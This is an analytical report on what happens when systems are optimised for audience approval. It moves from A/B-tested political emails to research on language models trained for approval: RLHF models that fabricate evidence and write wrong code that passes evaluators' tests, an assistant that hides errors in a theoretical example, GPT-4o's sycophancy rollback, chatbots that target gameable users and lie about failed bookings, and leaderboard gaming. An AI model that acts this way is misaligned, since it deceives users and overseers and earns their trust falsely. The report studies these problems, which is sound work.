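Political campaigns apply the same method to email. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign raised $690 million online, much of it through emails with subject lines chosen by A/B testing. One of the most successful was "Hey", which reads like a note from a friend.

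*Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023) examined more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and political organizations during the 2020 US election cycle. It measured six tactics for getting people to open a message. Three use the layout of the inbox to deceive recipients, for example with a "from" line that makes the email look like part of an ongoing conversation. The median active sender used these tactics 5% of the time. The other three, which include sensational subject lines, exploit curiosity or pressure recipients without directly deceiving them. The median active sender used these 37% of the time. Some emails also made misleading claims in the text, such as that another donor would match the recipient's gift.

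The researchers collected emails at different locations in the United States, which let them catch senders trying out different versions. They conclude that senders refine these tactics through A/B testing. But a collection of emails can't show how much of the manipulation is due to testing, because campaigns also copy one another and hire people who already know the tricks. The gap between 5% and 37% suggests that something restrains outright deception. Perhaps teasing and pressure work about as well and carry less risk to the sender's reputation.

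### How much campaigns persuade

Getting somebody to open an email is easier than changing their vote. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in the United States and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Their nine new experiments also averaged zero. They found persuasion in two situations. Campaigns persuaded voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. Contact long before election day also had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but that effect tended to fade.

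Testing can help a campaign find the voters it can persuade. The Scholars Strategy Network (2017) describes early experiments that the canvassing group Working America ran for this purpose. In one state, targeting voters based on the results produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting them based on polls, experience and intuition.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) examines what testing adds to advertising, using all 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents, who watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated video and then answered questions about the candidates. The average advertisement moved stated vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in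 2018, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Advertisements 50% more or less effective than average were common.

These figures come from people who answered immediately after watching. According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, effects in the surveys were about 100 times as large as effects in the field. At that ratio, an advertisement that moves survey answers by 1.5 points would move actual votes by about 0.015 points. Most field experiments could not distinguish an effect that small from zero, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

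Small advertising effects can decide a close election. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign with $5 million for media. If advertising costs $200 per additional vote, that budget yields 25,000 additional votes. Spending 10–13% on testing and the rest on the winning advertisement raised the total by about 15,200 votes, or roughly 60%. With a $1 million budget, testing added only about 1,600 votes, or 32%. The simulation assumes that advertisements differ as much in the field, relative to their average effect, as they do in surveys. Hewitt and colleagues knew of no test of this assumption.

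Research assistants also coded the advertisements for features that academics or consultants consider important, such as a negative tone, an angry message or an ordinary person as the speaker, to see whether anyone could have picked the winners without testing. In 39 comparisons across elections, only one feature had a statistically significant effect in the same direction every time. Pushier advertisements improved opinions of the candidate in both 2020 settings, but did not consistently win votes.

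This finding partly supports the argument about approval. Testing can find what persuades an audience even when no theory predicts it, so a search could exploit weaknesses the evaluator doesn't know about. However, if the features that work keep changing, voters may have few lasting weaknesses to exploit, or few as simple as a preference for angry messages. Most variations also make little difference. Hewitt and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,964 website experiments in which the average effect was almost exactly zero.

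### Language models tuned to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) replaced the human copywriters with two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained them on an audience's choices. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

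For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions of a text. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then played 20 audience members, each with its own personality, and a majority vote decided the winner. El and Zou trained the writing model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both versions. They then compared the trained model with the original on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to check the outputs for deception and other harms.

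These results are for training with text feedback, which on average won more often than training on the winning versions alone. The last two columns give the share of outputs that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresenting the product in the sales task, or for disinformation in the other tasks.

| Task and model | Wins against untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
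| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. The paper's abstract reports more striking pairs, such as 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but those two numbers come from different training methods. The harm figures are also relative increases from low starting rates. In sales, the rise is three or four more misleading pitches among 1,024. The clearest increase is Qwen's on social media, from about 17 posts with disinformation to 49. Llama's social media posts became both more accurate and more popular, so success with this audience did not always require deception.

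Populist rhetoric in campaign statements rose by about two to three percentage points. El and Zou count this as a harm but acknowledge that populism can reflect genuine public sentiment. Posts that encouraged unsafe behavior also became slightly more common.

The simulated audience members had the personalities of film characters, and *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* calls the use of so few invented people a significant limitation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by traits such as age, education and income. The trained models won at least as often on average, and misrepresentation and populism rose again. But disinformation in campaign statements did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

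The audience also saw only the two competing messages, without the product description or article behind them, so an invented detail could make a pitch more attractive but could hardly count against it. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

The researchers tested one of the trained models, a Llama model, on people. Participants preferred its sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This is good evidence that the simulated audience predicted which product descriptions people prefer. It is of little use for judging deception, because the model's misrepresentation had barely increased and participants stated preferences without buying anything.

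GPT-4o's verdicts may also be wrong. People checked 20 examples for each type of harm and mostly agreed with it, but 20 examples are too few to rule out a 1% error rate. When GPT-4o flags only one or two pitches in a hundred, errors at that rate could account for much of the total.

### Truth-in-advertising law

One of the products the models wrote sales pitches for was a Garmin watch case. The untrained model made no claim about the material. After training on winning pitches alone, the model mentioned "high-quality materials", and after training with text feedback, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone. The product description did not mention silicone.

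In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices, and El and Zou argue that the silicone claim could be unlawful under it. Applying such a rule requires someone to compare the claim with the product. Measuring sales doesn't require that comparison, and a buyer who never learns what the case is made of will not complain. A possible penalty gives the seller a reason to reject a false pitch even if it wins in testing. Disclosure rules instead inform the audience by requiring the seller to include facts, such as who paid for an advertisement, that testing might have removed because they put people off.

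The law prohibits only some of what testing rewards. El and Zou place the phrase "high-quality materials" in a gray area because it would be hard to prove false. Enforcement also tends to come after the audience has seen the claim, and a company faces consequences for its deception only if somebody holds it liable. AI companies can add their own restrictions. OpenAI rejected the job when El and Zou tried to train one of its models on election content through its public service, but they found no comparable block for sales or social media.

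### How far the comparison with AI training holds

A reader scrolling past a headline has no duty to judge whether it is accurate and loses almost nothing by clicking on a bad story. Developers pay evaluators to compare answers carefully, and can give them time, reference material and instructions to check facts. The evaluators' approval should therefore depend on accuracy much more than clicks do. This makes the frequency of tricks in campaign emails a poor guide to how often a model trained on careful ratings would mislead.

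The strength of the search differs in the opposite direction. People wrote all of Upworthy's headlines, and each test compared only a handful. Hewitt and colleagues' campaigns chose among videos costing about $15,000 each in the simulation. A language model can cheaply write thousands of answers for training to select from, so the small differences between professionally made advertisements don't set a limit on what such a search could find. *Moloch's Bargain* doesn't show what it could find either, because its models learned from the better of only two versions, in a single pass through the data.

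The finding that campaigns barely persuade anyone is also less reassuring than it appears, because voters in a general election usually know which party they prefer, and the opposing side is trying to persuade them too. An evaluator grading an answer on an unfamiliar subject has fewer settled beliefs to protect them. A chatbot trained for political persuasion can also reply to a person's objections, which an advertisement can't do.

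The people who ran these systems could notice that something had gone wrong. Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologized in 2015, saying "we kind of broke the internet". Facebook and YouTube discovered the fault in their click counts by comparing them with other measures, such as survey answers or the time people spent reading and watching. To make the same comparison for approval of AI answers, researchers need questions with known correct answers to check whether evaluators' ratings and the model's accuracy rise together.

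## An experiment in which training made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on questions with known answers and had people judge outputs from before and after the training. People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, although they were rarely more accurate. Wen and colleagues call this "unintended sophistry" because they had not told the models to mislead anyone. In most earlier studies of misleading AI, researchers caused the behavior on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive.

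### The tasks and the rewards

The first task, QuALITY, tests reading comprehension. Each question is about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, and several people working without a time limit had established the correct answer. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it.

The second task, APPS, consists of programming problems. Each comes with about 34 unit tests, which run a program on a given input and compare its output with the expected one. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

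Both models had 7 billion parameters. The reading model was a version of Llama 2 and the programming model a version of DeepSeek-Coder. After training them to imitate existing answers, Wen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

- **Task-specific reward (reading):** a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY stories, taken from an earlier study of AI debates.
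- **General reward (reading):** a reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models.
- **Programming reward:** a point for passing the two easiest unit tests. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63).

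The evaluators were 35 freelancers with experience in reading tasks, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who could program in Python. The freelancers had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced an output.

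### Approval without accuracy

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's actual accuracy barely changed, and fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

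With the general reward, the changes in approval, correctness and error rate together imply that the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by 9.3 points, so almost all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' error rate ended above the 50% expected from a coin flip. It rose by much more than their approval rate did, so they must also have rejected more correct answers than before.

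Evaluators also became more confident in some of their mistakes. In the reading task, they more often said they were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right. In the programming task, the increase was mainly in mistakes made with 75% confidence, perhaps because evaluators knew the problems were hard. The payment scheme discouraged them from answering "unsure", so these figures are only a rough guide to what they believed.

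Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task with both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the results. The effect also wasn't limited to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors with the trained model, depending on the reward used in training.

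### How the trained models won approval

Both the original and the trained reading model invented evidence for wrong answers or quoted the passage selectively. Evaluators often found the original model's evidence irrelevant or nonsensical, and some of its arguments supported one answer at the start and the other by the end. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and the errors in their reasoning were subtler.

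One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The original and trained models both chose the wrong answer, that publishers would receive more money. The original model explained this in general terms. The trained model presented what looked like quotations about a 2006 study by John Houghton and Peter Sheehan, including a claimed gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy, and an evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics". Wen and colleagues describe the evidence as fabricated, but at least part of it has a real basis, because the study exists and assumed the 50% return on research spending that the model mentioned. However, the evaluator missed that a benefit to the national economy is not evidence that publishers would receive more money.

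On the programming tasks, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. Training had not used the evaluators' tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read because they had more complicated branching and fewer separate functions. They contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

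Wen and colleagues compare two wrong programs for a problem about sums of numbers in a list. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its mistake was in a short function called "check", where an evaluator could easily find it. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, but it had no such function, so the evaluator resorted to writing tests. The program passed all of the evaluator's tests, and the evaluator approved it.

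Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Other researchers had used a similar probe to identify flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. One possible explanation is that this model didn't internally distinguish its wrong programs from its right ones.

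### Rewarding correct answers instead

As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the reading model only for choosing the correct answer and the programming model only for passing every unit test. Correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than under the approval-based reward signal. The problem was therefore that reward signal, which gave credit for wrong outputs that looked right, and not reinforcement learning itself.

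The control is more informative for programming than for reading. In programming, both rewards checked the program itself and differed only in how thoroughly they did so. When the model was trained on all the tests, evaluators' confidence matched the programs' quality better. In the reading task, the control reward depended only on the chosen answer and ignored the argument. The arguments remained unconvincing, and many evaluators answered "unsure". This shows that a model doesn't learn to argue persuasively if nobody rewards its arguments. A better judge who still read and rewarded arguments might have produced a different result.

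### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. The evaluators in the reading task could open the whole passage but had time to read only about a fifth of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF rewards when evaluators see only part of what an AI system did.

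In their model, the evaluator sees some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the AI's work by its expected value under that belief. Training then favors whatever looks best to the evaluator. Let G be the true value of what happened and G_obs the value that the evaluator infers. Two errors are possible:

- overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

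A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another if its average overestimation and average apparent value are both higher. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

A small example, adapted from one of theirs with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. An AI assistant can try to install some software, with a 50% chance of success. Success is worth 6 points, not trying is worth 0, and an error that the user sees is worth −5. An error that the assistant hides is worth −8, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. The evaluator sees only a log, which is empty if the assistant hid an error or never tried. If the evaluator thinks that 10% of empty logs conceal an error, they value an empty log at 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8.

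| What the assistant does | True average value | Value the evaluator infers |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −1.0 | 2.6 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.8 |

Showing errors is the best choice and hiding them is the worst, but hiding them gets the highest rating because the evaluator overrates it by 3.6 points on average. Showing errors would get the highest rating only if the evaluator suspected that more than 62.5% of empty logs concealed an error. An evaluator who knew that the assistant hid every failure would value an empty log at −8, and hiding errors would no longer benefit the assistant.

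Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases where the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose no policy both looks best and is best. Then the policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so the gap between its apparent and true value must be wider. That gap equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Compared with the best policy, then, either overestimation is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation is lower in a way that reduces true value, which they call *overjustification*. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work they did last week, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

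The reading experiment also fits the definition. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, average overestimation is the share of answers that are wrong but approved. With the general reward, this share rose by 9.3 points and approval rose by 9.4, so the trained model shows deceptive inflation compared with the original. The theorem assumes unlimited feedback and perfect optimization, and it does not estimate how large the effect would be in an ordinary training run.

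One possible remedy is to give the learning algorithm a model of what the evaluator can see and is likely to believe. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four simple cases where ordinary RLHF failed. The modified algorithm found the best policy in three of them, although the researchers attribute one success to luck. Using it with real people would require a good model of their beliefs, and even with a perfect model, their feedback may not be enough to determine what they want.

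### The dispute over the shortened stories

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports two problems in the reading experiment's code that the original paper had not mentioned. First, the model received only about the first 482 tokens of each story during training. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified about 88% of the shortened training stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. Second, the reward models were not given the story, so they couldn't check an argument against it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

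They then reran the general-reward experiment, this time giving both the model and the reward model the full story. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of stagnating. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original pattern seems to depend on the particular model or prompts as well as on the missing text.

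Chandna and colleagues published a reply from the original researchers in an online version of their critique. In it, the researchers say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They add that developers with limited computing power commonly shorten inputs.

The criticism is serious because the argument about approval depends on convincing falsehoods being easier to produce than convincing truths, and shortening the stories largely guaranteed that they would be. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by arguing better, so the reading experiment provides little evidence about models that could earn approval by being right. The model may still have been able to find some right answers, since rewarding correct answers improved accuracy in the control, which presumably used the same shortened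 stories.

The experiment still supports the narrower finding that training against a reward model made human evaluators accept more wrong answers, even though they had the passage. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations. Their improved model was still wrong 28% of the time, and its arguments for those wrong answers may also have become more convincing.

This criticism applies less to the programming result. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The experiment's main weakness is that it had only ten evaluators, and the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

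### Time limits and stronger models

More time would probably have reduced the evaluators' errors, especially in the reading task, where they could have checked quotations against the passage. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so the size of this benefit is unknown. They point out that the public ratings many developers rely on often come from anonymous users who spend about a minute per comparison. The evaluators' three minutes and financial incentive to be right were generous compared with those conditions, but not compared with what a paid expert would have.

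Both models were small even by 2024 standards. A stronger model can answer more questions correctly and so has less to gain from defending wrong answers, as the rerun with Llama 3.1 suggests. But on questions too hard for it, it can write better arguments and more elaborate programs, which take longer to check. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that o1, a much more capable model from 2024, sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out important facts. That is evidence of misleading behavior in a stronger model, but it doesn't show that training on approval caused the behavior.

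Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from ordinary users. But they doubt the experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on paid annotators' judgments.

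## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and training on user ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Researchers call such flattery sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI had added users' ratings to the rewards used to train the update.

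### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, finished on Friday, and monitored it over the weekend. By Sunday, staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

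OpenAI found that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one exchange, reported by Bloomberg and retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the update.

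### The new reward signal

ChatGPT users can rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

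A modest increase in the weight given to user ratings can make training favor flattery over honesty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the primary signal but two points higher on user ratings. If user ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.1 points higher overall. At 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

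OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and the company published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The case is therefore good evidence that a mix of rewards that includes user approval can make a major product sycophantic, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

### Why testing missed the problem

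Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. The test measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The new reward had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings in the test were weak evidence that the model had improved in any other way.

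OpenAI's expert testers talked to the model before the launch. Some were concerned about its changed tone and style, and some thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

After the release, people complained publicly. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Simon Willison called the problem "a big story" and said several journalists had already contacted him about it. OpenAI says it was watching usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but neither of its accounts mentions a fall in ratings. Users may have approved of individual answers and still disliked the overall pattern. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant has little reason to give a thumbs-down,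 but the praise looks less convincing once other people post screenshots of terrible plans getting the same response.

User ratings were one signal among several in a routine update, so the optimization pressure was modest. This supports the claim that approval can diverge from quality even without extreme optimization. The quick withdrawal suggests that flattery anyone can recognize can be caught and corrected, but it offers less reassurance about errors that users can't see, such as the faulty programs that passed evaluators' own tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

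OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block launches over behavior problems even if the A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account, the company blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily in training. Like YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time, this change would do little about mistakes that users never discover.

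### Whether people prefer sycophantic answers

Researchers at Anthropic had found signs of the problem two years earlier. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe how the answers in 15,000 pairs that people had compared differed on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. People favored truthful answers, but agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer they preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

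Sharma and colleagues next wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. For each, they generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored these sycophantic answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

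Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, but they were judging someone else's misconception, which Sharma and colleagues expected to make them more reliable than the user who believed it.

Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to what users liked and repeated their mistakes. Some sycophancy was already present before that stage, so ratings cannot be the only cause.

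In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues point out that agreeing with a user is often correct, so they graded agreement separately for valid and invalid claims in three collections of human preferences. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers playing users, Chatbot Arena from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

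| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, and much of the preference for agreement was for agreement with claims that warranted it. But Chatbot Arena's voters probably most resemble people rating their own ChatGPT conversations, and they favored agreement most strongly when users were wrong about moral or personal matters. So the setting in which people give ratings seems to matter a great deal.

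AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions and, for comparison, on instructions that favored the opposite value. The difference in inappropriate agreement grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 points after 1,000. This fits the claim that optimization amplifies a judge's errors, but the researchers had picked 20 values that were likely to show the effect. When they used 20 randomly chosen values instead, the difference was positive for some and negative for others.

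### Effects on users

Flattery would be a smaller problem if users discounted it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version to endorse the participant's actions and another to disapprove of them.

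Participants who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher. Across the three experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality. In another experiment, participants who believed the answer came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a person, but it influenced both groups equally.

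These results support a central part of the argument, because the answers that distorted people's judgment also received better ratings. However, the study had no neutral chatbot for comparison because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, or from their dislike of it. The researchers also measured intentions immediately after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologized or returned to the chatbot.

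### Singling out users who can be manipulated

A model trained on user ratings could learn to flatter only the users who reward flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). One language model acted as the chatbot and others played its users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

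In the therapy simulation, users described a temptation such as drug use or theft. Some users, whom the researchers call "gameable", gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, while others rewarded sound advice. The chatbot could get the highest average rating only by treating the two groups differently. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, it learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while still advising the other 98% appropriately. The descriptions implied that gameable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but it also learned to target them without that hint.

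Average measurements can easily miss such behavior. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with them. When Williams and colleagues ran existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training. OpenAI's promised sycophancy tests could fail in the same way if they don't include the kinds of users a model has learned to target.

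Attempts to prevent the problem were only partly successful. Mixing in standard safety data helped little in the therapy simulation, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it had an unwanted effect in a travel-booking simulation where the booking system failed without the user seeing the error. The chatbot trained on ratings alone learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to recognize as misconduct.

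The simulations show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often it happens with real people. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated ratings don't represent those of real users, though they think a small minority might plausibly rate this way. They also note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who will rate its answers, so it can't tailor its tricks to each of them. A chatbot with a memory of its users has much more information it could use to do so.

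### Leaderboards decided by votes

User votes also affect training through public leaderboards, because AI companies compete for high rankings. Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) ranks models by Bradley–Terry scores calculated from its visitors' votes.

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and promoted the Arena score of one of them, Maverick, which ranked second. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" of Maverick in the Arena. LMArena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving this version, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena described the version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. The standard version of Maverick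 ranked 32nd.

The site already had a method, called style control, for separating an answer's style from its content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated how much length and formatting affected the votes and adjusted the scores accordingly, which changed the ranking. With style control, the experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth.

The drop of three places is small compared with the distance to 32nd, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the experimental version's advantage. Its friendly tone may explain some of the rest. Arena later extended the method to count emojis and measure how positive an answer sounds. The experimental version's answers may also have been better in ways that deserved votes. The Decoder notes that many models had very close scores, so ranks can exaggerate differences in quality.

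Style control can also overcorrect. Arena acknowledges that the method relies on observed correlations, and that longer answers may win because they are better, for example when they include a worked explanation. Adjusting for length would then remove some of the credit for that explanation.

Companies can also raise their leaderboard scores by choosing among many versions of a model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would, on average, be about two standard errors too high. Singh and colleagues also trained models on varying amounts of Arena data. As its share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a test of similar prompts increased from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as overfitting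 to the leaderboard, though some of the gain could be real skill at the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that enters its own models on the leaderboard. Arena disputed some of their claims and defended showing the best models more often, saying this improves the experience for users.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how often 14 models agreed with users when they should not have. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit such agreement, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. An AI grader, which matched human verdicts about 92% of the time, judged whether each model had failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged.

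The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. Some Claude models had rates close to zero, which shows that developers can almost eliminate the behavior, at least on this test. On average, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers designed the messages to provoke sycophancy. The newest models in the study were Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it doesn't cover models released in late 2026. It also doesn't measure how much any company's models improved after the GPT-4o update.

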